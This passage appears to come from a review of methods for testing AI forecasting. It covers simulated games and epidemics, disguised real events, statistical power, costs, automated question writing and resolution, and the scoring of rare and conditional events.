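Lee and colleagues tested how much 24 models know about the game by giving them 206 statements to mark as true, false or unknown. Only someone who had read the source code would be likely to know one of the true statements, that each pass of the simulator has 16 phases. Most statements came in pairs, one true and one made false by changing a single detail, and the two never appeared in the same prompt. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and "unknown" scored zero, so marking a statement true or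 false raised a model's expected score only if it was more than two-thirds sure.

The strongest models showed good knowledge of the game. Claude Fable averaged 0.90 points per statement and Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Llama 4 Scout came last with −0.11. Some models also attributed features of later SimCity games to Micropolis. Twenty of the false statements described such features, including subways and water pipes. On average, models marked 16% of these statements as true, and GPT-5 Mini marked 60%.

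Models that knew more about Micropolis also forecast it better. Stronger models may simply be better at both, so the researchers adjusted for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale of general ability estimated from many benchmarks. The table shows the correlations after this adjustment. A positive number means that, among models of similar general ability, those that knew more tended to forecast better.

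| Subject of the statements | Number of statements | Yes/no questions (5% to 95%) | Tail questions | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game's workings, such as disasters, zoning and power | 152 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| What drives the figures in the report | 26 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| The built-in cities | 28 | −0.05 | −0.53 | −0.11 |
| All statements | 206 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

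Forecast accuracy rose with knowledge of how the game works, but not with knowledge of its particular cities. This is more consistent with models applying general rules than with models remembering places. However, most models scored below zero on the statements about cities, so they had little knowledge of them to use. The weak result for tail questions is surprising because many of these questions concern disasters, where knowing the rates in the code should help most. Models may know that a disaster exists without knowing its rate, or they may fail to use the rate when they forecast.

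The test has some flaws. Claude Fable, which drafted the statements, got the highest score. GPT-5 Nano answered "unknown" 98% of the time, so its score of about zero reflects caution as much as ignorance. Adjusting for how often models declined to answer barely changed the correlation for ordinary yes/no questions. The correlation for numerical questions is less certain, because one of two statistical methods could not rule out zero. Even a solid correlation would not prove that knowing the rules caused the better forecasts, since models that know a lot about Micropolis may also differ in ways the index does not measure.

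### Giving a model a manual

An experiment can get closer to the cause by giving a model extra knowledge and measuring the change. CivWorldBench did this with an "expert" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose manual and tools raised its completion score from 28% to 51%. The manual contained the game's formulas, the logic of its computer players, and lessons from other games. The expert could also keep notes as it worked through the questions.

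In the standard worlds, with reports on every civilization, the help raised the model's score from 17% to 56% for identifying hidden rules, from 30% to 63% for predicting the direction of an intervention's effect, and from 39% to 55% for numerical forecasts. Its score on questions about events, such as whether a civilization would capture a city, stayed at 20%. The base rates printed with those questions may have already given the unaided model the most useful part of the manual.

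Li and colleagues also ran smaller experiments on another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which had no tools. These experiments show more clearly what kind of knowledge matters. The table shows how much of the trend's error the model's numerical forecasts removed. The starting figures differ because each comparison used a slightly different set of questions.

| What the model received | Error removed without it | Error removed with it |
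|---|---|---|
| A short guide to the rules | 27% | 25% |
| Notes on three other games | 27% | 35% |
| An account of later events in the same game | 29% | 35% |

The guide made no significant difference, perhaps because the model already knew the rules, or because knowing the rules does little to help predict how a game between computer players will go over hundreds of turns. The notes on other games helped about as much as the account of later events, which deliberately leaked part of the future. A model that had studied a few earlier games could therefore improve by that much even if the tester kept every outcome secret.

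This fits ForecastBench-Sim's results, which suggest that models don't know how FreeCiv games usually develop. Developers could teach models this by training them on simulated games, which would threaten the test more than having a rulebook in the training data.

### Changing the rules

If models rely on remembered rules, changing the rules should hurt their forecasts. The June version of ForecastBench-Sim could not test this because all its games used one ruleset, which Lee and colleagues listed as a limitation. Of CivWorldBench's 250 varied worlds, 128 use FreeCiv's "classic" ruleset, which has different units, buildings and technologies. The civilizations play in teams in 60 of the 250.

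Gemma 4 31B reduced error relative to the trend by 21% in the standard worlds but only 13% in the varied ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's reduction rose from 27% to 29%, and with the manual and tools it stayed at 37%. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did better in the varied worlds. These results suggest that familiarity with the standard rules can't explain most of the models' success. But the classic ruleset is also public, so the models may have been familiar with both, and the varied worlds may be easier or harder to predict for other reasons.

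Lee and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which the model has to infer some rules that the tester withholds. Suppose the tester in the earlier example secretly raises the chance of the disaster from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 per turn. The probability of at least one disaster in the next 144 turns is then 76%. The city's log would typically list nine or ten disasters in 960 turns, which is enough for model B to get close to the right answer. Model A will still answer 25% if it relies on the code it has read without checking it against the log.

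Current models would probably find such a test hard. On CivWorldBench's questions about hidden rules, such as how often disasters strike, the best unaided models were right 50% of the time. Always picking the most common of the three levels would be right 40% of the time in the standard worlds, and the expert with the manual was right 70% of the time. Much of the difficulty is therefore knowing what to look for.

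### Invented economies

LLMMatrix, a project by Jake Prokopets that is seeking money on the funding site Manifund, would test models on a fictional economy instead of a familiar game. A short program defines a country, and models forecast what follows a shock, such as a 5% fall in its currency. No model can have memorized the country's history, and the program can compute the right answer.

In a small pilot, four models answered ten questions about one economy with five variables. Leaving out a single question reversed the models' ranking. A more useful finding was that some models relied on textbook economics instead of the numbers they were given, and so got the direction of exchange-rate changes wrong. When Prokopets asked for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Flash's average error rose by 78%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by 6%.

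Models can therefore still use what they already know when the country is fictional. Prokopets bases every parameter on the economic literature, so a model trained on economics starts with an advantage, much as model A did. The simulator's code is also public, and later models may learn from it. The proposal is to build several economies with different structures and ask at least 50 questions, which would make it harder for a model to do well by knowing just one economy.

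### Real events in disguise

Another approach is to use real events and disguise them. In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) used five past events, including a conflict between the US and Iran, the threat of a US ban on TikTok and the escalation of US tariffs. They turned news reports and social media posts into a dated timeline for each event, replaced every name, and shifted all the dates in a timeline by the same amount, up to 180 days. A model reads the timeline up to some date and forecasts what comes next. Unlike in a synthetic world, the outcomes are public, so the test depends on the model not recognizing the events.

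Three language models acted as auditors and tried to identify each event. Even if an auditor could name only the type of event, the researchers changed more details and repeated the audit. They would not release a timeline while any auditor could name the specific event.

The researchers then restored the real names and dates, and scores rose by an average of only 1.0 point on a 100-point scale for probability forecasts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the forecasts don't depend on remembered names. But restoring the names would also have changed little if the models had already recognized the events through the disguise. Some events are hard to disguise, such as a country repeatedly raising tariffs on its trading partners. The auditors' failure to name the events is evidence against this explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because in backtests models have benefited from remembered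 outcomes that they never mentioned in their reasoning.

The shifted dates give some further protection on questions about when something will happen, since a model that gives the real date will be wrong. But the gaps between events stay the same, so a model that recognizes one event and knows its real date can work out the shift and correct all the other dates. Prokopets considers masking inadequate for economic data, citing a 2025 study by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which GPT-4o could recall exact figures for unemployment and the stock market.

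Even a perfect disguise would hide legitimate knowledge along with the remembered outcomes. A forecaster who doesn't know which president is threatening tariffs can't consider how often that president carried out earlier threats, which is one of the first things a real analyst would check.

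## Luck, sample size, speed and cost

Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster leads by 0.07. If it doesn't happen, their scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecaster trails by 0.13. A forecaster who knows the exact probability will therefore lose to the other 30% of the time.

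Over many such events, the better forecaster leads by an average of 0.01, which is the other forecaster's excess score. On a single question, the lead has a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.09, where 0.20 is the difference between the two possible leads. The variation due to luck on one question is therefore about nine times as large as the average lead due to skill.

### How many questions a comparison needs

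Good and bad luck partly cancel out over many questions. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the average lead is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. A lead is significant at the conventional 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In this example, the expected lead of 0.01 reaches 1.96 standard errors at about 320 questions.

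A test with 320 questions would still miss the difference half the time, since the measured lead is as likely to fall below 0.01 as above it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, known as 80% power, the expected lead has to be 2.80 standard errors, which takes about 660 questions. In general, comparing a forecast f with the true probability q takes this many questions:

n = 4z² × q(1 − q) / (f − q)²

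Here z is 1.96 for the first standard and 2.80 for the second. Because the error f − q is squared, distinguishing a forecaster who is off by 5 points from a perfect one takes four times as many questions as distinguishing one who is off by 10. With a 5-point error, 80% power requires about 2,600 questions.

Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* simulated 1,000 contests between a forecaster who always knew the true probability and others whose forecasts contained random errors. In contests of 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant in fewer than half the contests.

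Real AI systems are often harder to tell apart than the two forecasters in the example, because they can disagree by much more than 10 points on a question. On the 1,417 past questions of Bench to the Future 2, Liptay and colleagues found that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 beat one running on Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.012, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.021. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.18 per question, twice the example's. At that level, detecting a true gap of 0.01 with 80% power would take about 2,600 questions. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes at least 1,000 hard questions, which is the right order of magnitude.

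Liptay and colleagues say their question set can detect differences of 0.004. That is close to the best case, because the narrowest interval they report is about ±0.0045 and most are between ±0.006 and ±0.010.

A small gap between scores can be more reliable than a larger one if it is measured on more questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) compared models on 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini by only 0.006, but it came out ahead in 99.1% of 10,000 new sets of questions drawn at random from the original set, allowing repeats. In a separate experiment on only 500 questions, breaking questions into smaller ones improved Gemini 3 Pro's score by 0.009, and the improvement held in 94.4% of the random sets. The researchers call this improvement significant, though the usual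 two-sided standard would require it to hold in about 97.5% of the sets.

Live comparisons with people use even fewer questions. In spring 2026, Metaculus's bots and Pros shared 99 questions, and the Pros led by 1.25 points, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.6 points. If future questions vary as much, a lead of that size would become statistically significant after about 830 shared questions. At three seasons of this size a year, collecting that many would take almost three years, and few of the original models would still be in use.

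### Correlated questions

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues used, 121 were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza. Forecasters had to predict, for example, whether at least 10 hostages would be released alive under a negotiated agreement and whether the UN would count at least 2,170 aid trucks in December. A ceasefire would make both more likely, so a forecaster who happened to expect one could score better on dozens of questions at once.

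Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of questions. If the questions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the leads on two questions in the same group, then:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With groups of ten questions and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the example needs about 1,850 questions instead of 660. If the correlation is 1, each group of ten provides as much information as one question.

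In spring 2026, Metaculus gave some of its bot-only questions less weight to counteract possible correlations. When it removed the weights as a check, the same ten bots led, with only eighth and tenth place swapped. The weights mattered little for choosing the bot team, but they don't measure how uncertain the bots' scores were.

Bosse and colleagues checked for repetition by having a model compare random pairs of questions on the same topic. The model rated 70% of the pairs completely different and only 2% quite similar. This is good evidence that there are few near-duplicates, but weaker evidence that the questions are independent. The questions about hostages and aid trucks are different, for example, but the same agreement could decide both.

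### What replays can and cannot remove

A simulator can remove most of the luck in outcomes by running the same world many times. If an event's true probability is 70%, the share of 1,000 replays in which it happens has a standard error of √(0.21/1,000), or about 0.015. A forecast of 60% is about seven standard errors from the true probability, so replaying this one question is enough to show that 60% was a worse forecast than 70%. Showing the same thing with real events, which happen only once, would take hundreds of questions.

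But that result is about one question. The same model might be 10 points off on a question about technology and 40 points off on one about war. To compare two models in general, a tester still needs many different questions and worlds. With one question per world, the uncertainty in the average lead has two parts:

variance of the average lead = B/W + L/(W × N)

W is the number of worlds and N is the number of replays of each world. B measures how much the true lead varies between worlds, and L measures the luck in a single outcome. Adding worlds reduces both parts, while adding replays reduces only the part that contains L.

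The FreeCiv test has 1,100 yes/no questions but only eight games, so correlation between questions about the same game is a serious limit. If a powerful civilization is about to collapse in one game, for example, that would affect the answers to many questions about it. If the correlation between questions in a game were 0.2, the 1,100 questions would provide about as much information as 39 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of questions about the same eight games would provide only as much as 8/0.2, or 40. The real correlation is unknown, but a large question count can be misleading for this reason.

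Lee and colleagues measured the problem in the experiment where models revised a forecast after a piece of news. On average, the revisions made forecasts worse by 0.002. The researchers recalculated this average using eight games drawn at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and got a 95% interval from a loss of 0.016 to a gain of 0.009. Drawing models at random instead gave a narrower interval, from a loss of 0.005 to a gain of 0.002. The choice of games was the larger source of uncertainty, and the experiment does not show whether news would help models in a new set of games.

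In the Starsim epidemic test, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between models' general ability and the accuracy of their forecasts without vaccination. Resampling the replays gave an interval from 0.75 to 0.76, but resampling the models gave a much wider one, from 0.49 to 0.88. Neither interval accounts for the uncertainty from having only four outbreaks.

CivWorldBench has many more worlds and far fewer replays. Li and colleagues use 475 worlds and calculate their main confidence intervals by resampling whole worlds, to account for correlation between questions in the same world. They tested the two most expensive models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 190 moments, each from a different world. If scores vary between worlds as much as they do in Lee and colleagues' games, using 190 worlds instead of eight reduces the uncertainty from the choice of worlds to about a fifth.

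Lee and colleagues could have made a similar trade by spreading their 8,000 FreeCiv replays across 80 games, with 100 replays each. Their results would have depended much less on the particular games, but the standard error for an estimated probability of 70% would have been 4.6 percentage points instead of 1.5. The probabilities of rare events would also have been hard to estimate well, because an event with a probability of 1% would occur only about once in 100 replays.

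Replays also do not remove the random variation in a model's own answers. Liptay and colleagues ran an Opus 4.6 agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 38% of the questions, its forecasts fell on both sides of 50%, although the question and the available web pages were the same each time. The standard deviation of its forecasts on a question averaged 8 percentage points. In the FreeCiv and Micropolis tests, Lee and colleagues asked for each forecast only once, so their intervals do not include this variation.

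### Computing time and model charges

Simulating outcomes can take very little computing time. Micropolis takes about 110 milliseconds to simulate ten years of a city's future on one processor core, so 1,000 replays take less than two minutes. Replaying all 30 snapshots in the test 1,000 times each would take about an hour.

FreeCiv is much slower. Lee and colleagues took about three hours on 27 cloud machines to play 8,000 continuations to turn 210, and the saved games take up 92 gigabytes. The models answered faster. In an earlier run with one question per prompt, 23 of the 24 models finished about 2,000 prompts each within 41 minutes, and the last took 85 minutes because its host limited the number of requests.

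Running all 24 models cost $174.15 for FreeCiv, $40.99 for Starsim and $32.31 for Micropolis, about $247 in total, or roughly a fifth of a cent per forecast. Most of the FreeCiv bill, $148.05, went to the experiment with news, in which every prompt contained the whole report and a single question. The other 1,400 FreeCiv questions cost $26.10 across all models, because the researchers put up to 50 in one prompt.

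These charges are low partly because the models gave quick answers from a short report (about 4,900 tokens in FreeCiv). Liptay and colleagues tested agents that searched saved web pages for five or six minutes per question, at $0.15 to $0.50 per forecast. That is roughly 80 to 260 times as much as in the simulations. The difference is due more to the research than to the use of synthetic worlds, since an agent with tools would also cost more in a simulated world.

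Simulated tests such as CivWorldBench can be expensive to run. Its prompts for numerical forecasts have a median length of 78,100 tokens in the largest standard worlds, and the models reason before answering. Li and colleagues used about 5,000 processor-core hours to run the game and the equivalent of 3,600 hours on an Nvidia H20, a chip for running AI models. They also spent about $2,500 on calls to commercial models. To limit that cost, they tested Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on only a tenth of the benchmark.

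These figures exclude the time researchers spent building the tests, repairing the simulators and checking the results, and that time may be the largest expense. Lee and colleagues also warn that the charges they report are for the runs they recorded and don't estimate the cost of refreshing the benchmark.

### Prizes, professional forecasters and waiting

Live tests cost more and take much longer. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reports $175,000 a year in prizes for its bot tournaments. The main tournament awards $50,000 every four months, and a smaller one awards $1,000 every two weeks. The main tournament scored 297 questions in spring 2026, so its prize came to about $168 per question.

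The prize money mostly pays other people to build forecasting systems. A developer that already has one can enter a tournament for little more than the cost of its model calls. The organizers must also write and resolve questions and recruit skilled people for the human comparison. In spring, the ten Pros made 984 forecasts. If each took half an hour, the comparison on 99 questions would have taken almost 500 hours of skilled work.

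Prize money cannot make forecasting questions resolve sooner. The spring tournament ran from January 7 to April 15, and its questions resolved between January and May. A developer who changed a bot in January could learn from the early questions within weeks, but had to wait months for the full result. By then the developer might have changed the bot again, since the rules allowed updates during the tournament.

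Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 spring questions (9%), so nobody received a score on them. Bosse and colleagues put the site's historical annulment rate at about 8%. Losing 9% of the questions widens a confidence interval by only about 5%, but the loss could matter more if the annulled questions were unusual, for example if ambiguous wording was most common in questions about war.

Simulations also fail, but fewer of their failures affect the results. Five of the 8,000 FreeCiv replays froze, and froze again when Lee and colleagues reran them. Two others lost the civilization through which the program observed the world. The researchers replaced all seven with new replays. Replacing a replay because of what happened in it can bias the estimated probability, but each replacement changes an estimate based on 1,000 replays by at most 0.1 percentage points.

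| Test | Size | Time needed to get the answers | Main recorded costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis | 3,600 questions per model | Under 2 minutes per snapshot | $32 in charges for 24 models |
| FreeCiv | 1,800 questions per model | About 3 hours on 27 machines | $174 in charges for 24 models |
| CivWorldBench | 18,499 prompts | 5,000 processor-core hours | 3,600 GPU-hours and $2,500 in charges |
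| Bench to the Future 2 | 1,417 questions | None, since the events are past | $0.15 to $0.50 per forecast |
| FutureEval, spring 2026 | 297 scored questions | Up to about five months | $50,000 in prizes, plus the work of ten Pros |

### Writing and settling questions automatically

Bosse and colleagues built a system that automates much of the organizers' work. For each news article or company revenue forecast, an AI agent searches the web and proposes up to seven rough questions, and another agent adds exact resolution rules. Other agents grade each question on whether it is worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to settle automatically, and only questions with the top grade on all three are kept. The system produced 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, and 1,499 remained after this filtering and the removal of duplicates.

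Web search was essential. In earlier experiments without it, models invented sources for settling questions and asked about events that had already been rescheduled, such as a space mission postponed to the following year.

After the events, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. The system sent the 131 questions they disagreed on to a fourth agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5. An expert then checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that three should have been annulled and that the system had given the wrong result on four. From this sample, the researchers estimate that about 96% of the questions are unambiguous and can be settled, and that the system settles about 95% correctly. The 95% intervals are wide, from 1.1% to 8.4% for questions that need annulment and from 1.6% to 9.8% for wrong results.

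The estimated annulment rate for the automated questions is about 4%, half of Metaculus's historical 8%, but the estimate's interval includes 8%, so the automated questions may not be better. A separate group of expert forecasters read 149 of the questions and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. They found another 17% trivial or uninteresting. Liptay and colleagues later used the same questions for Bench to the Future 2 and removed 82 of the 1,499 for ambiguity, timing problems or a risk of wrong answers.

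A small share of wrong answers can considerably increase the number of questions a test needs. Of the four errors in the sample, two reversed the correct answer and two missed an annulment. If 2% of answers are reversed at random, events with a true probability of 70% are recorded as happening 69.2% of the time. The expected gap in score between forecasts of 70% and 60% then shrinks from 0.010 to 0.0084, and the number of questions needed for 80% power rises from about 660 to about 950. A large automated question set can make up for this loss, but only if the errors are random.

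The agents' errors in looking up answers may not be random. The agents had trouble with databases that require a search form, and with showing that an obscure event had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organizations connected with Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they took a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. Gemini 3 Pro was also the most accurate forecaster in the study, and if it makes the same mistake when it forecasts an event and when it looks up the answer, its score will be too good. This probably doesn't fully explain its 0.015 lead over GPT-5, but it would matter in a closer contest.

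The main saving is labor. Settling a question by hand took an average of 13 minutes, even with help from AI, so settling all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. FutureSearch says that writing the questions costs far less than forecasting them at an expert level.

The researchers still have to wait months for results. The system finished writing its questions on October 2, 2025, and the researchers determined the answers between January 15 and 22, 2026. They could shorten the delay for models released later by saving the web research from October and giving it to those models, but the models would then be predicting events that had already happened, which is called retrodiction.

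Writing more questions at once also can't fully replace testing over a longer period. If a system wrote 10,000 questions about the same three months, many would depend on the same wars, court cases and budget disputes. As with the eight FreeCiv games, a tester would eventually learn more from a new period than from more questions about the old one.

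## Rare events and what would have happened otherwise

After an intelligence failure, analysts may conclude that a different decision would have prevented it. Nobody can check such a claim, because history happens only once. IARPA set up its FOCUS program to find better ways of judging such claims. The typical question was how history would have changed if someone had acted differently on a given date. According to IARPA, research in several fields had found that best practices drawn from experience are generally ineffective, and nobody had systematically studied how to improve this kind of reasoning. The program therefore had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, which organizers can run again with one decision changed. IARPA credits FOCUS with helping analysts answer such questions correctly, but its summary gives no accuracy figures.

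History is also a poor test of forecasts about rare events. If each of 100 countries has an independent 1% chance of a coup this year, there is a 37% chance that no coup happens anywhere, in which case a forecaster who answered 0% for every country gets a perfect Brier score. A tester would need about 3,100 independent questions, with about 31 ending in a coup, to have an 80% chance of telling a forecaster who correctly says 1% from one who says 2%. A simulator can supply more cases by replaying events from a saved state. If an event has a 1% probability from that state, 1,000 replays will produce it about ten times, enough to estimate the probability to within about 0.3 percentage points.

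### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people look for the forecasters who predicted it. As Lee and colleagues note, *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) showed that scoring only the extreme events that happened rewards forecasters who exaggerate. Suppose 1,000 towns each have a 2% chance of a flood, and 20 of them flood. An honest forecaster gives every town 2% and an alarmist gives every town 50%. Scoring only the 20 flooded towns would favor the alarmist.

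| Forecaster | Brier score on the 20 flooded towns | Brier score on all 1,000 towns |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (2%) | 0.960 | 0.020 |
| Alarmist (50%) | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If we score only the towns that flooded, the alarmist wins easily, and someone who gave every town a 100% chance of flooding would do better still. Exaggeration normally worsens a Brier score, but this test leaves out the towns where the alarm was false. A forecaster who expects to be judged only after disasters can therefore get a better score by exaggerating the risk than by reporting it honestly.

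A simulator lets testers choose rare events without looking at whether they happened. Lee and colleagues pick questions about rare events by their true probability and score each forecast against all the replays, including the many in which nothing goes wrong. If an event has a true probability of 2%, a forecast of 2% scores best, and forecasts that are too high or too low lose points.

Choosing questions by true probability has a milder drawback. Suppose two cities look identical in the report, but hidden details make the chance of a disaster 1% in one and 41% in the other. The best forecast from the report is 21% for both. Only the first city's question enters the tail set, where the forecast looks 20 points too high. A forecaster with incomplete information will therefore tend to overestimate the probability of events in a tail set, even without making a mistake. Testing whether models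 are really alarmist also requires checking how they do on other questions and how well simple methods do with similar information.

### How models forecast rare events

The events in the 940 Micropolis tail questions, many of them disasters, had an average true probability of 1.5%. Lee and colleagues found that all 24 models overestimated how likely these events were, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30% across models. More capable models overestimated less.

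The models still had some skill. Measured in excess bits, where lower is better, the base rate from other cities scored 0.124, and 16 of the 24 models did better. GPT-5.5 was the best, with 0.048. No model beat a constant forecast of 5%, which scored 0.035, but that forecast relies on information the models did not have, namely that every event in the set has a probability of 5% or less.

The size of the error depended heavily on the prompt, so it can't be attributed to the models alone. The researchers gave eight of the models questions about five of the cities and varied the number of questions per prompt. Forecasts of rare events were on average 15 percentage points too high with one question per prompt and 7 points too high with 50. Part of this gap came from the prompt's use of 0.65 as an example of the answer format. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 on 24.5% of its single-question prompts.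 Excluding all such answers narrowed the gap but did not close it.

In FreeCiv, the models' forecasts of tail events averaged 21%, although the events' true probability averaged 2%. The base rate from other games, which involves no model, averaged 17% on the same questions, so most of the gap could arise without alarmism. The same type of question can have a low probability in one game and a high one in another, so a forecaster who can't tell the games apart will give forecasts that are too high on the tail set.

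On questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, the models erred in the other direction, with forecasts averaging 31% when the true probabilities averaged 50%. In the lowest tenth of this range, where true probabilities were around 9%, the average forecast was 26%. In the highest tenth, where they were around 91%, it was 38%. The models thus gave similar forecasts for likely and unlikely events. The correlation between forecast and true probability was 0.19, compared with 0.47 for the base rate, which no model beat on these questions.

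The models did worst on 50 nearly certain events, whose true probabilities averaged 98%. Always answering 50% would give an excess Brier score of 0.233 on these events, and every model scored worse. The average across models was 0.406, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 64 percentage points.

A model can score well on FreeCiv's tail questions just by giving low probabilities to everything. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first of 24 models on the tail questions but 22nd on those between 5% and 95%, and GPT-5 Nano ranked second and 23rd. Gemini 3 Flash ranked 18th on the tail questions and first on the others. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.70. In Micropolis it was 0.76, so models that did well on the tail questions mostly did well on the others too. The Micropolis results are therefore better evidence of skill at forecasting rare events.

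The FreeCiv forecasts were weak mainly on whether an event would happen or a quantity would reach a given level, where they were 21 to 26 points too low. When asked which of two civilizations would be ahead on some measure, the models showed no overall bias and a correlation of 0.48 with the true probabilities. This fits the suggestion that models can read the current state of a game but don't know how FreeCiv games usually develop. More thinking time helped only a little. When the researchers raised the reasoning setting of seven models on 200 questions, five improved, but all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

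### Learning a fact and changing the world

A forecaster may want to know what follows if something turns out to be true, or if someone makes it true. Lee and colleagues call the first kind of question a natural conditional, as when a model is told that a FreeCiv civilization lost three cities after turn 60. An interventional question would suppose that someone edited the saved game at turn 60 to remove three of that civilization's cities.

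The civilization is three cities smaller in both cases, but the forecasts should differ. Suppose a neighbor attacks in half of all replays, and that the civilization loses three cities in 80% of the replays with an attack and 10% of those without. Someone who learns that the cities fell should raise the probability of an attack from 50% to 89%:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

News of lost cities is a reason to expect further losses, because the attacker is probably still there. If a tester deletes the cities instead, the forecaster learns nothing about the neighbor, and the probability of an attack stays at 50% unless the neighbor now sees an easy target.

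A government choosing a policy usually needs to answer an interventional question. Lee and colleagues cite Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, who argued in 2017 that forecasts conditional on a policy matter most to decision makers but cannot be resolved in the real world. If the government adopts the policy, nobody sees what would have happened without it. Comparing countries that did and did not adopt it can mislead in the same way as the news about the lost cities, because countries often adopt a policy in response to trouble that would have affected the outcome anyway.

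### Revising a forecast after news

Lee and colleagues tested natural conditionals with 400 pairs, each made up of a FreeCiv question and a fact. In 185 pairs, the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 percentage points. For those pairs, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. They were much worse at judging how far to move. Across all 400 pairs, the true probability changed by an average of 7 points, while the models moved their forecasts by about 18.

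Repeating the question accounted for little of the change in the models' forecasts. In a control experiment on 100 of the pairs, the researchers told the models that the game had continued but that there was no new information, then asked the question again. Forecasts moved by 2.7 points on average, compared with 18.7 points on the same pairs when the models received a fact.

Averaged over models, the revisions rose about one for one with the true change, but they scattered widely around it, so a user could not correct the overreaction by a constant factor. The worst results came from 56 pairs in which the news concerned the same quantity as the question, for example when a civilization lost three cities and the question was how many it would have later. On these pairs, the revisions raised the excess Brier score by 0.053 on average, and 23 of the 24 models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse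 after the news than before it. On the other 344 pairs, the revisions lowered the score by 0.006, so the overall effect was close to zero.

Even an improved score doesn't show that a model used a new fact well. Suppose the true probability is 60%, and a model raises its forecast from 30% to 40% after reading an irrelevant fact. Its score improves because its first forecast was too low. On the 36 pairs with irrelevant facts, most models improved slightly.

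Most of the error was present before any news arrived. A forecaster who knew the true probability before the news and then ignored the news would have had an excess score of 0.015. The best model, o3, scored 0.089 after revising its forecasts. The number of replays also limits what this experiment can show about small changes. A probability estimated from 100 replays, the minimum for each fact, can have a standard error of 5 percentage points. In 172 of the 400 pairs, the researchers could not tell the true change from zero.

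### Forecasting the effects of a vaccination campaign

Lee and colleagues' interventional questions ask for the number of new infections after a vaccination campaign in the Starsim simulator. A good answer has to allow for thresholds. In the mildest outbreak, each case would lead to 1.8 others if everyone were susceptible (6 contacts a day × 10 days × 3%). By day 20, about 91% of the population still is, so each case leads to about 1.64 others. The vaccine prevents 95% of infections per exposure, which gives these figures for the start of the campaign:

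| Share vaccinated | New infections caused by each case |
|---|---|
| None | 1.64 |
| 25% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.24 |

At 25% coverage the outbreak keeps growing, but more slowly, and at 50% it begins to shrink. A forecaster who assumes that vaccinating half the population halves new infections will be far off.

The models took the vaccine into account. Of the 23 models that answered every question, 22 did better than they would have by repeating their own forecasts for an outbreak without vaccination. Models with greater general ability tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.67). The average excess CRPS at day 40 fell from 239 people at 25% coverage to 142 at 50% and 78 at 90%. A large campaign leaves far fewer infections to misjudge, so this decline doesn't prove that the models understood large campaigns better.

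These scores combine two abilities, predicting the outbreak and predicting the vaccine's effect on it. A model that underestimates both could get a good score by luck. Even without vaccination, only 7 of the 24 models predicted outbreaks better than the standard epidemic equation.

Some models did surprisingly badly on a simpler task. The report described two separate regions, and the one with more infections was about to vaccinate 90% of its people. The models had to predict which region would have more total infections later. The other region overtook it in essentially every simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost certain of the right answer, but Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 did about as badly as a forecaster who gives the right answer a 32% probability. Lee and colleagues left the eight questions of this kind out of their main results because a model could answer all of them correctly just by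 reversing the current ranking.

### Overreacting to edits

CivWorldBench scores predictions of an edit's effect separately from forecasts of the game itself. On the standard worlds, Li and colleagues found that ten of eleven models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but all eleven had negative scores for its size. Predicting no effect scores 0, so every model would have done better on this measure by ignoring the edit. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and nine models scored below −0.3.

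Even when a model predicted the direction of an effect correctly, it predicted more than twice the real size in 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. Other predictions were too small, so dividing every predicted effect by the same number would not fix the problem.

The placebo edits, which should matter little, moved the forecasts about as much as the real ones. For Gemma 4 31B, the most selective of the eleven models, the average movement after a placebo was 81% of the movement after a real edit. The figure was 88% for Opus 5, 102% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 133% for Nemotron 3 Ultra. When GPT-5.6 Sol had a manual and tools for calculation, its figure fell to 14%.

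Li and colleagues conclude that the models overreact when told of a change. The randomness of the game can't explain the negative scores, because predicting no effect would still score 0. Some of the shift in the forecasts may be variation between two answers from the same model, which would appear after both real edits and placebos. In Lee and colleagues' control experiment, that variation was small compared with the response to news, though the models there gave a single probability rather than forecasting a range of future quantities.

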